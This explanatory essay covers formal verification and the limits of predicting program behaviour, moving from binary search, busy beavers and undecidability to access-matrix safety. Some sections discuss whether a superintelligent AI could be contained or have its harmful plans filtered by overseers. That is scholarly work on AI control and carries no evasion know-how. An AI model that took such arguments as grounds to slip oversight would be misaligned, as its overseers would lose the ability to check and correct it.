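# Predicting everything a program's initial specification entails, and verifying that it is all safe

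## What would it mean to verify everything a program can do?

A computer system's *initial specification* is what its designers fix before it runs: its code, objective, rules and, if it learns from examples, its data and training procedure. Everything the system later does follows from this specification and from what it encounters while running. This raises the questions of how much of that behaviour people can foresee and whether they can prove that all of it is safe. The main method for such proofs is *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically, usually with machine-checked steps, that a program meets an exact description of what it must or must not do.

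Binary search, a program of about ten lines, is enough to introduce most of the concepts. It finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. A list of a billion entries takes about thirty looks. *Loop invariants* (2012), a study of the proof technique described below, repeats a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that the idea behind binary search is simple but the details are surprisingly tricky, so many programmers get it wrong on their first few attempts.

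### Binary search and its proof

Here is the program in simplified notation. The array *a* has *n* entries, numbered from 0 to *n* − 1, and the division rounds down.

```
low = 0
high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2
    if a[mid] = key:  return mid
    if a[mid] < key:  low = mid + 1
    otherwise:        high = mid - 1
return -1
```

A *formal specification* is a mathematically exact statement of what a program must or must not do. The specification for binary search has a precondition, which the caller must meet, and a postcondition, which the program must meet. The precondition is that the entries of *a* are in increasing order (repeats allowed). The postcondition is that if the result is 0 or more, then *a*[result] equals *key*, and if the result is −1, then no entry of *a* equals *key*. The specification doesn't mention halving, so a program that checked the entries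 one at a time would also meet it.

The proof has to cover every array and every key at once, so it cannot follow any particular run. It uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that every pass through the loop leaves true. For binary search the invariant is that *low* is at least 0, *high* is at most *n* − 1, and if *key* occurs anywhere in the array then it occurs somewhere from position *low* to position *high*. In outline:

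1. At the start, *low* to *high* is the whole array, so the invariant is trivially true.
2. On each pass, *mid* lies between *low* and *high*. If *a*[*mid*] equals *key*, the program returns a correct answer. If *a*[*mid*] is smaller than *key*, then so is everything before it, because the array is sorted. The key can only be further right, and moving *low* to *mid* + 1 loses nothing. The case where *a*[*mid*] is larger is the mirror image.
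3. If the loop ends without finding the key, *low* has passed *high*. No positions remain between them, so by the invariant the key is not in the array, and −1 is correct.

This shows that any answer the program gives is right, but not that the program always gives one. To show that it does, the proof needs a *variant*, a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot shrink for ever. Here *high* − *low* is a suitable variant, since the loop stops once that difference drops below zero.

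Software can check all this. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in prover, and *DAReing to reduce the annotation overheads of verified programs* (2017) uses binary search to show what a Dafny programmer has to supply: the precondition, the postcondition, the invariant, and (when the prover cannot find it unaided) the variant. The invariant is usually the hard part because it has to capture how the particular implementation works, while a postcondition describes only inputs and outputs (*Inferring Loop Invariants by Mutation, Dynamic Analysis, and Static Checking*, 2014). No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is correct (the question is *undecidable*), but people can still prove a particular program correct, as here.

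*Testing* means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. A quiz on binary search in Communications of the ACM shows how this differs from proof. One failing input was enough to show that a version was faulty, but readers had to find an argument that the version that was supposed to be correct actually was. They could not realistically have tested every input, because an array of just ten 32-bit numbers can have 2^320 different contents, which is more than 10^96.

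### The bug in the proved program

Step 2 of the proof includes the claim that *mid* lies between *low* and *high*. This looks obvious, since the average of two numbers always lies between them. The developers of Why, a verification tool, distributed a binary search in C with a formal specification, an invariant and a variant. They included this claim as an axiom, a statement that the prover accepts without proof. *Comparison between CPBPV, ESC/Java, CBMC, Blast, EUREKA and Why* (2008) reproduces the axiom: if *x* ≤ *y*, then *x* ≤ (*x* + *y*)/2 ≤ *y*.

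That is true for mathematical integers. But Java's ordinary integer type, like C's on most systems, has 32 bits and can hold values only up to 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. In Java, a larger sum wraps round and comes out too small by 2^32. Suppose the program is searching one stretch of a very large array, as one version in the Java library allows, with *low* = 1,500,000,000 and *high* = 1,600,000,000. The sum should be 3,100,000,000, but the program gets −1,194,967,296, halves it, and looks for the array entry at position −597,483,648, which does not exist.

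Joshua Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the binary search he had written for Java's standard library contained exactly this fault, and that it was there for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Bloch had learned to write binary searches from Jon Bentley, whose 1986 book *Programming Pearls* contained the same fault, even though Bentley had both proved his version correct and tested it. The failure occurs only with an array of roughly a billion entries, a size that was inconceivable in the 1980s but common by 2006 at Google, where Bloch worked. It stops a Java program with an error, while in C the consequences are unpredictable.

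One repair is to compute *mid* as *low* + (*high* − *low*)/2, which never forms the large sum and gives 1,550,000,000 in the example. Bloch also offered a repair for C, but it still added two signed integers, and the C standard leaves the result undefined when such a sum overflows. Antoine Trux, a reader at Nokia, pointed this out, and Bloch corrected the line in 2008.

Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not enough and that one has to test it too. That is sound advice, but it understates the fault in the original proof. Bentley did test his program, but in 1986 he could not have tested it on a billion-entry array. Trying to prove the program correct for 32-bit integers would have exposed the fault without such an array, because the claim about *mid* is false for those integers and cannot be proved. Verification researchers have recognized this, and Marché and Filliâtre list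 the program under "Arithmetic Overflow" in *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL*.

*A survey of binary search* records a long-running argument over whether to blame the algorithm or the integer type for the overflow. One could keep the old line and add a precondition that the array has at most 2^30 entries. The sum of the two indices then never exceeds 2^31 − 2, so the proof holds for 32-bit arithmetic, and anyone who passes in a larger array has violated the precondition. Calling a program "correct" therefore means little without saying what specification it meets and under which assumptions.

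Statements of that last sort are *environment assumptions*, which a proof takes for granted about the hardware, the users, any attackers and the surroundings. One is that integer sums never overflow, which Bentley's proof depended on without listing. Another is that nothing else changes the array during the search. A proof also depends on the compiler to translate the program faithfully, and on the runtime and the chip to run the translated program. The unproved parts that must work for the proof to hold of the running system form its *trusted computing base*. The *verification boundary* separates the code that the proofs cover from the code that people trust without them.

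### Safety and liveness

The binary search proof had two parts, one showing that any answer the program returns is right and the other showing that it eventually returns one. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) showed that any property of a program's individual executions can be split this way.

Alpern and Schneider treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that has finished just repeats its last state) and a property as the set of runs it permits. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. Formally, any run that violates it has a finite opening portion after which every continuation is also a violation. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, which means that every finite opening portion has some continuation that satisfies the property. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety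 property and a liveness property.

"Binary search never returns a wrong answer" is a safety property, and proving it takes an invariant. "Binary search eventually returns" is a liveness property, and proving it takes something like the shrinking variant. A safety property in this sense need not involve danger. Someone watching a system run can be certain of a safety violation after finitely many steps, but never of a liveness violation, because the answer might still come. Adding a deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property. If an answer must come within one second, the observer can tell whether it did once the second is up.

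Much of what people want from a dangerous system can be stated as a safety property. For example, a crossing barrier must not rise while a train is coming, and a drug pump must not exceed a certain dose. These properties are about trains and patients, but a program only handles signals.

### From the code to the world

A *requirement*, as opposed to a formal specification, is what people want to be true in the world, whether or not anyone has written it down exactly. The standard account of how the two fit together comes from Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*. Write P for the program, S for its formal specification, A for the environment assumptions and R for the requirement. (Jackson and Zave use E where this notation has A.) Then a complete argument that the program does what people want has two parts:

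P satisfies S

S, A ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entail": anyone who grants everything on its left can deduce what stands on its right.

Their worked example is a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A visitor puts in a coin and pushes the barrier part of the way round, after which the barrier carries on by itself and nudges the visitor inside. A small computer can lock and unlock it. The zoo's main requirement R is that entries never exceed payments. (They need not strictly alternate, since a teacher may want to pay for a whole class and then send the children through.)

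R cannot serve as the program's specification, because the turnstile signals only coins and pushes to the computer, not entries. The program also cannot make anyone pay. Jackson and Zave require a specification to mention only events that reach the computer, constrain only events that the computer controls, and depend only on what has already happened. So they look for facts about the turnstile that would let such a specification guarantee R. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries never exceed pushes, and it is enough to keep pushes from exceeding coins. The computer cannot forbid a push, but nobody can push a locked barrier. A hydraulic damper also ensures that at least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before anyone can push again.

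From these facts they get a specification that a programmer can implement. When the number of pushes has caught up with the number of coins, the program must lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds, and it must not unlock it until another coin arrives. (A second requirement, that the machine should not keep out people who have paid, leads to a rule that it unlock within 250 milliseconds.) The argument for R is then the chain

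entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

where the mechanism of the barrier guarantees the left-hand inequality, and the program, the lock and the damper between them guarantee the right-hand one.

Now suppose the damper wears out and successive pushes can come 500 milliseconds apart. A program that waits 700 milliseconds before locking, in case another coin arrives, still meets S. (Jackson and Zave recommend waiting because the turnstile then runs more smoothly.) But a visitor can now get in without paying. The program hasn't changed and its proof still holds, so rereading the proof will not reveal the problem.

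This is why only "P satisfies S" is purely a matter of code. P and S are both texts, and once the rules of the programming language are fixed, either P meets S or it doesn't, whatever anyone knows or thinks about zoos. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) makes the same point: a specification gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about its environment. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) says this check is entirely objective and can be automated, provided one knows all the relevant properties of the program and the computer it runs on. Because of that condition, the check still depends on the trusted computing base.

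The deduction from S and A to R is logic too, and a machine could check it if people wrote A and R down precisely enough, which Easterbrook notes is difficult and perhaps expensive. But the deduction only shows that R holds *if* A does. Someone still has to check whether A is true of the dampers and visitors, and whether R is what the zoo really wants. Easterbrook calls this validation and regards it as inherently subjective, since two competent people can disagree about what is true of the world or what the customer needs.

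A valid deduction can rest on a false assumption that nobody questioned. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde considers a car that releases its own handbrake when the driver wants to set off. The software cannot detect what the driver wants, so the designers reason that the driver wants to start exactly when the driver presses the accelerator, and that the accelerator is down exactly when the engine speed rises. They conclude that the software should release the brake when the engine speed rises. But switching on the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so the brake can release when nobody is trying to drive. Van Lamsweerde adds the easily overlooked condition that the specification and the assumptions must be consistent with one another, since anything can be deduced from contradictory statements, including that the car is safe.

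### Four places where a guarantee can fail

The specification S can be too weak, or can describe the wrong thing. If the postcondition for binary search said only that a non-negative result points at the key, a program that always returned −1 would meet it. Even the full specification allows any position of the key when it occurs several times, so a caller who relies on getting the first one will sometimes get another.

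**The assumptions**, A, can be false when the system goes into service or become false later. Examples are the overflow, the worn damper, the air conditioning and an unsorted array. Marché and Filliâtre's specification allows for the last case. A non-negative result is still right if the array is out of order, because the program compares the entry with the key before returning its position. Only "not found" depends on the sorting.

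**The trusted computing base.** The proof covers the program as written, but the computer runs a translation of it on physical hardware. The compiler may mistranslate a comparison, or a memory fault may flip a bit of *high* halfway through the search. Testers have found errors in real verified software just outside the part that was verified.

People who write proofs by hand skip steps that look obvious, and sometimes a skipped step is false. With a proof checker, they have to supply every step, but they also have to trust the checker, which is itself a program and can have bugs. They are also still responsible for the axioms. In the Why example, the prover was given the axiom about averages as an assumption, so checking the steps that followed from it could not have shown that the axiom fails for 32-bit integers.

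## Why do programs surprise the people who wrote them?

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Her account still allows a program to surprise its programmer. She noted that the engine could work out formulas that nobody had worked out before, and that people could give it invented formulas and get numbers they would not otherwise have thought of obtaining.

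The mathematician Alan Turing disputed the stronger claim. Turing (1950) wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated carelessly. He might hurriedly assume that the voltage at one point equalled the voltage at another, forget that he had assumed it, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment. (Bentley's assumption that the average of two indices lies between them was a similar mistake.) Turing attributed the opposite view to the assumption that as soon as a mind has a fact, all its consequences come to mind too. He thought this assumption was false, though useful in many circumstances.

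Philosophers call the idealization *logical omniscience*. A logically omniscient person knows everything that follows from what they know. This follows from the usual mathematical treatment of knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* sets out. There, Alice knows a statement if it is true in every situation she cannot rule out. Suppose she knows *p*, and *p* entails *q*. Then *q* is true wherever *p* is, including every situation she cannot rule out, so she knows *q* too. The definition leaves out the time she would need to work out *q*, so by this standard anyone who knows the rules of chess already knows whether White can force a win.

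A logically omniscient programmer could be wrong about what users will type or whether a chip will fail, but would never be surprised by what the program did with known inputs on working hardware. Real programmers have to deduce what a program will do, and the deduction can be very long even when the program is very short.

### Three small programs

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. This program looks for an exception:

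```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
stop
```

Each test is easy because only finitely many primes lie below *n*. Anyone can follow the program step by step, but it stops only if the conjecture is false, so running it could disprove the conjecture but not prove it. As of early December 2026, nobody had announced a proof or a counterexample. Computer searches have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception, but infinitely many remain.

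A similar trick works for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The conjecture bears on how evenly the primes are spread. Let L(*i*) be the smallest positive whole number divisible by every whole number from 1 to *i*, and let D(*n*) be L(1) × L(2) × … × L(*n* − 1), with D(1) = 1.

```
n = 1
while (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/D(n) - n²/2)² < 36n³:
    n = n + 1
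stop
```

When *n* is 4, for example, D(*n*) is 1 × 2 × 6 = 12. The fractions add up to about 3.10. Subtracting 8 gives −4.90, and the square of that is about 24, far below the limit of 2,304. Martin Davis, Yuri Matiyasevich and Julia Robinson showed in 1976 that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when this inequality holds for every *n*. So the program stops only if the hypothesis is false.

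For most of the past two centuries, nobody could have said whether the four-line program would stop. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The program therefore runs for ever. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) predicts that getting from the announcement to "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. People can now be sure what the program will do, but they don't yet understand well why it does it.

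The last example, which does stop, is a *Turing machine*, an idealized computer that moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s and follows a fixed table of rules. This one has five states, A to E, and starts in state A on a tape of 0s. In its table, the entry 1RB means "write 1, move right, go to state B".

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
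| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | stop | 0LA |

In its first seven steps, the machine writes four 1s and erases two of them. It continues back and forth like this for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989. It is the five-state *busy beaver*, which means that no other five-state machine of this type runs longer from a blank tape before stopping. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables for such a machine, so 44 bits are enough to specify one.

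A modern computer can run the 47 million steps easily. But there is also a shortcut, which Pascal Michel described in his work on busy beavers. Every so often the machine is in state A, reading a 0, with a solid block of *n* 1s just to its right and nothing else on the tape. What happens next depends on the remainder when *n* is divided by 3:

| Block length *n* | Next block length | Steps taken |
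|---|---|---|
| 3*k* | 5*k* + 6 | 5*k*² + 19*k* + 15 |
| 3*k* + 1 | 5*k* + 9 | 5*k*² + 25*k* + 27 |
| 3*k* + 2 | none (the machine stops) | 6*k* + 12 |

Starting from a blank tape (*n* = 0), the lengths are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The machine stops at 12,284 because it is the first length to leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. The fifteen step counts add up to 47,176,870. The whole run can be worked out in a page of arithmetic, though hardly anyone would guess that from the table of rules.

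Proving that no other machine beats it was much harder. After eliminating redundant tables, the proof had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. Most of the methods for showing that a machine never stops work like the loop invariant for binary search. They find a set of configurations that includes the starting one and none where the machine stops, and in which every step leads to a configuration that is also in the set. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs because no general method worked on them. One of them settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. A computer taking a billion billion steps a second would need over 10^26 years to reach that loop. The proof checker Coq verified the whole result, including that this machine never stops, in under an hour on 13 processor cores.

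### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that many systems have no shortcut like the one for the busy beaver. He calls this *computational irreducibility*, meaning that the only way to find out what the system does at step *n* is to go through all the steps before it.

Wolfram's favourite examples are *cellular automata*, such as a row of black and white cells that all update at once according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and white otherwise. If the row starts with a single black cell, a simple formula gives later rows without simulating the steps in between. After 2^20 steps (about a million), for instance, exactly two cells are black, each 2^20 places from the start. Rule 30 is barely more complicated. A cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour if the cell or its right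 neighbour was black, and otherwise takes the same colour as its left neighbour. Yet the pattern looks random down the middle, and Wolfram looked for a comparable formula without finding one.

Failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. According to *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011), Wolfram doesn't seem to take a position on whether he means that no shortcut exists or only that none has been found. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) describes a technical weakness in his original definition. A calculation might reach step *n* through intermediate results that differ slightly from the system's own. The system would then be reducible under a literal reading of the definition, even though the calculation had saved no real work.

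Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, repaired this. They call a function *f* irreducible if computing *f*(*n*) requires following approximately the same path as computing *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on up to *f*(*n*). Most of the technical work goes into defining "approximately". They proved that if a system is irreducible, no computation of its *n*th state can be faster than simulating it. Wolfram's idea needed this result, but to apply it to Rule 30, someone would first have to prove that Rule 30 is irreducible.

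Even if Rule 30 is computationally irreducible, much about it can still be predicted. A white cell with two white neighbours stays white, so black can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction. After 1,000 steps from a single black cell, every cell more than 1,000 places away is still white. The proof takes two lines, and the same bound holds at every step, however hard the pattern in the middle is to compute. Irreducibility makes a system's exact state hard to predict, but a safety property usually concerns something much coarser.

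People make a similar mistake when they assume that nothing can be proved about a program with too many states to check. With *b* bits of memory there are 2^*b* possible states, so 300 bits, which is less than ten ordinary integers take up, allow about 2 × 10^90. No computer will ever go through them one at a time. Suppose, though, that a 300-bit counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 at each step, and wraps round to 0 when it reaches 2^300. It passes through about 10^90 states and is even in all of them, because it starts even and both adding 2 and wrapping round keep it even. A large number of states rules out exhaustive checking, but whether it rules out a proof depends on whether someone can find an invariant like this one.

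### Programs that choose their own moves

Chess programs raise a different difficulty, because their programmers want moves that they could not have thought of themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discussed this in two 2008 essays, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. If you could always predict exactly where a stronger player would move, you could play at least as well by making the moves you predicted. So a programmer who builds a program that plays better than they do cannot always predict its exact moves, but can still be confident that it will beat them.

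You can expect to lose to a champion without being able to predict their moves. Yudkowsky explains this by comparing the champion with a random player. Suppose you write down your probabilities for the champion's next move, say 30% for one move and 20% for another, and then replace the champion with a machine that picks moves at random with those probabilities. Move by move, you are just as uncertain about the machine as you were about the champion, but you no longer expect to lose. You know which final positions the champion is steering towards and how good they are at getting there, and a list of probabilities for single moves leaves that out.

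This sort of prediction is useful, but it rests on a track record, not a proof. It also fails when the players are well matched, and it depends on knowing the goal. The goal is easy to know in chess because the rules define exactly which positions count as wins. If the programmers had accidentally swapped the values of winning and losing, a stronger program would lose more reliably.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, used the same observation to argue that no person can accurately predict the decisions of an AI that is smarter than any person. If someone could, they could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the AI, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than anyone.

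This argument is roughly right about exact actions, but someone with a copy of the AI's program, its inputs and enough computing time could predict every action by running the copy. That person would be relying on the AI's intelligence, so the argument rules out only prediction by unaided thought. Even then, some actions are predictable. When a chess player has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it as well as a grandmaster.

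Yampolskiy's argument does not extend to every property of what the AI does. Suppose a chess program passes each move it selects through a short piece of code that rejects illegal moves. A beginner could read that code and prove that the program will never move a bishop along a row, however well it plays. Knowing this wouldn't make the beginner any better at chess, so Yampolskiy's contradiction doesn't arise. He defines unpredictability as the inability to predict *specific* actions consistently, and he allows that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. His proof does not rule out all guarantees about a smarter system.

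Properties that have no simple check are a better reason for worry. Whether a chess move is legal depends only on the game so far, but the harm a plan would do may depend on consequences that the smarter system has worked out and its overseers have not. A filter for harmful plans would have to foresee those consequences too, so predicting whether a plan is harmful may be nearly as hard as predicting the plan itself.

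### What "unpredictable" can mean

People who call a program unpredictable may mean that nobody could predict it even in principle. The best-known theorem of this kind is that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For a single program, the closest example is a 748-state Turing machine that Blanchard and colleagues mention. It searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and stops if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove this from the ZF axioms alone. Someone willing to assume more could prove it.

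More often the prediction is possible but takes too much work, or nobody yet knows how to make it. Turing had a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies alone to predict the answer to an untried number. But anyone with the program could have found that answer within two seconds by running it.

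Claims about how hard something is to work out also go out of date. In 1963 Tibor Radó, who invented the busy beaver problem, called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a solution in 1983. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value, but an online collaboration proved it in 2024. Blanchard and colleagues now predict, with some self-mockery, that nobody will ever prove the six-state value. They have better grounds than Radó or Brady did, because some six-state machines encode problems that look extremely hard. One of them, Antihydra, starts from the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down (8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, ...). It stops if the odd numbers outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. By a probabilistic estimate, the chance of that is about 10^−224,394,395, but when Blanchard and colleagues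 wrote in 2025, nobody could prove that it won't happen. They warn that bad estimates of this sort have given a 100% chance of stopping for machines that provably never stop.

Many surprises in ordinary software occur simply because nobody thought to check for them. The overflow in Bentley's binary search is an example. A line of arithmetic would have revealed it in 1986, and a faster computer would not have helped, because the hard part was thinking to ask whether an overflow could occur.

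## Do undecidability theorems rule out proving a program safe?

No algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This theorem goes back to Turing's work of 1936 and settles the *halting problem*. Its proof takes only a few lines. Suppose someone has written a program H that always answers correctly, so that H(*p*, *x*) is "stops" if program *p* stops on input *x*, and "runs for ever" if it doesn't. Then they could also write this program, which takes the text of a program as its input:

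```
G(p):
    if H(p, p) = "stops":  loop for ever
    otherwise:             stop
```

When G runs on its own text, it loops for ever if H(G, G) is "stops", and it stops if H(G, G) is "runs for ever". H is wrong in both cases, so no such H can exist.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. *Rice's theorem* covers any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The proof is a *reduction*, a translation of one problem into another which shows that a solution to the second would solve the first. Take a property that some program *q* has, but that a program running for ever without output lacks. To find out whether a machine M stops, write a program that first runs M, keeping any output hidden, and then behaves exactly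 like *q*. The new program has the property exactly when M stops, so an algorithm that could always recognise the property would solve the halting problem. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a *q* that lacks it.)

The theorem is narrower than people often assume. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that it concerns what a program computes, not how the program is built. For example, anyone can decide whether a Turing machine has five states by counting them. Fox also stresses that the theorem rules out an algorithm that decides every case, so it may still be possible to decide a particular one.

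### Run any program, then do harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used a reduction of this kind to argue that nobody could reliably control an AI far more intelligent than any human. They consider a program that takes a Turing machine T and an input I:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

Running T harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world. So HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops on I, and an algorithm that could determine whether any given program will harm people would solve the halting problem. This part of the argument is correct. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input. They also reject formal verification as a solution. They argue that it works only for highly restricted programs, while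 a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input and run on software written in a *Turing-complete* language (one that can express any algorithm).

After the paper appeared in a journal, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER accepts the theorem but observes that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers choose which program to write. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Designers could also avoid the assumption about running any program by building an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. CSER concedes that complex AI systems may still be unpredictable in practice and that this is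 a serious source of risk.

The reply is right about the main point, since people can prove a binary search in Java correct even though Java is Turing-complete. CSER may be too optimistic in adding that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle. Antihydra, for example, is just one of the possible six-state Turing machines, and nobody designed it to be hard to predict.

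A machine can also be provably safe even if it can run arbitrary programs. The proof about HaltHarm relies on T being unable to affect the outside world. A machine that ran any program it was given, but only in that isolated way, would be universal and provably harmless. The difficulty arises when the machine's actions in the world depend on the outcomes of those programs, as they presumably would in a useful AI.

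Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly, requiring the control to stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run. A control that stopped every harmful program and some harmless ones would fail this definition, though it might protect people well.

### Can an access right leak?

Forty years earlier, in *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked how far anyone can foresee the consequences of the much simpler rules that determine who may use which files on a shared computer.

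In their model, *subjects* (such as users or running programs) hold rights over *objects* (which include files and the subjects themselves). An *access matrix* has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. The designers fix a starting matrix and a list of commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a short list of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. Commands contain no loops, and users can issue them in any order.

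In one example, anyone can create a file and thereby own it. The owner can give anybody the right to read, write or execute the file, but can't give away ownership. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and lets Joe execute the first and read the second:

| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | – | – | own | own |
| **Joe** | – | – | execute | read |

Before giving Joe access, Sam might want to know whether Joe could pass on the right to read Data. Joe can't, because only an owner can grant that right, and nobody but Sam ever owns Data. Sam's sole ownership is an invariant, since it holds when Sam creates the file and no command transfers the ownership of an existing file.

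Harrison and colleagues wanted to answer such questions for any set of commands. They say that a right *leaks* if some command enters it into a cell that did not contain it just before. A starting matrix is *safe* for that right if no sequence of commands can lead to a leak. (Anyone using the test should first remove the people they trust, such as Sam, who could obviously hand out the right but won't.)

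They proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every set of commands and every starting matrix, and they did it by building a Turing machine out of access rights. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next square. The symbol on a square becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state is also a right of this kind, held by the subject for the square that the machine is reading. Here is a tape containing W, X, Y and Z, with the machine in state *q* at the second square:

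| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s1** | W | own | | |
| **s2** | | X, *q* | own | |
| **s3** | | | Y | own |
| **s4** | | | | Z, end |

Suppose that on reading X in state *q*, the machine should write Y, move left and enter state *p*. The corresponding command checks that s2 has the rights X and *q* over itself, deletes both, and enters Y in their place. It then gives s1 the right *p* over itself. If the machine moves past the end of the tape, another command creates a new subject. At most one command applies at any time, so users can only run the machine forward step by step. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, so an algorithm for deciding safety would solve the halting problem. Harrison and colleagues also encoded a universal Turing machine, which can run any other, and so obtained a single fixed set of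 commands for which no algorithm can correctly decide safety for every starting matrix.

None of this makes Sam's files harder to analyse. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification", who would only have to consider restricted or individual cases.

Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for one restricted case, *mono-operational* systems, in which every command carries out a single operation. Such a command can't both create a subject and give it distinguishing rights, so a leak never needs more than one new subject. This limits the length of the shortest sequence of commands that causes a leak, and an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. For a system with four rights and a matrix the size of Sam's, the limit is 61 commands. Sam's system is not mono-operational, though, because creating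 a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Harrison and colleagues admitted that the case was too restricted to model interesting systems.

Their proof for this case also had a mistake, which several textbooks reproduced. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* traces it to the claim that one can ignore commands that delete or destroy things, since commands test only for the presence of rights. Their counterexample has one subject with a right *r* over itself, one command that enters *r* there and one that deletes it. Deleting *r* and entering it again is a leak by the official definition, because the cell didn't contain *r* just before it was entered again, but without the deletion there is no leak. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and the algorithm still works with a higher limit (116 commands in the example above).

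In the counterexample, nobody gains a right they lacked at the start, so calling the system unsafe seems odd. Tripunitara and Li think that Harrison and colleagues probably meant to ask whether a right can appear in a cell that did not contain it in the *starting* matrix. With that definition, the original proof is correct. The mistake was therefore partly in the specification, because the exact definition of a leak did not match the intended one.

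Later work narrowed down where undecidability begins. Bishop recounts in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that Harrison and Ruzzo considered systems that never delete or destroy anything. Safety is still undecidable for these systems if commands can test for two rights, but is decidable if each command tests for only one.

Another approach is to fix the commands and ask what follows from those alone. In 1976, the year of the undecidability result, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, explains that researchers developed this *take-grant* model in response to the negative result. It has four rules:

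- Someone with the *take* right over *y* can acquire any right that *y* has.
- Someone with the *grant* right over *y* can give *y* any right of their own.
- Any subject can create new subjects or objects and have any rights over them.
- Any subject can give up its own rights.

Under these rules, rights can also flow from the receiver of a grant back to the granter, which is easy to miss. Suppose *a* can grant rights to *c* but can't take rights from it, and *c* has a right over *b* that *a* lacks. If *c* cooperates, *a* can get that right in four steps. First, *a* creates a new object *d*, with both take and grant rights over it. Then *a* gives *c* the right to grant to *d*, *c* grants *d* the right over *b*, and *a* takes that right from *d*.

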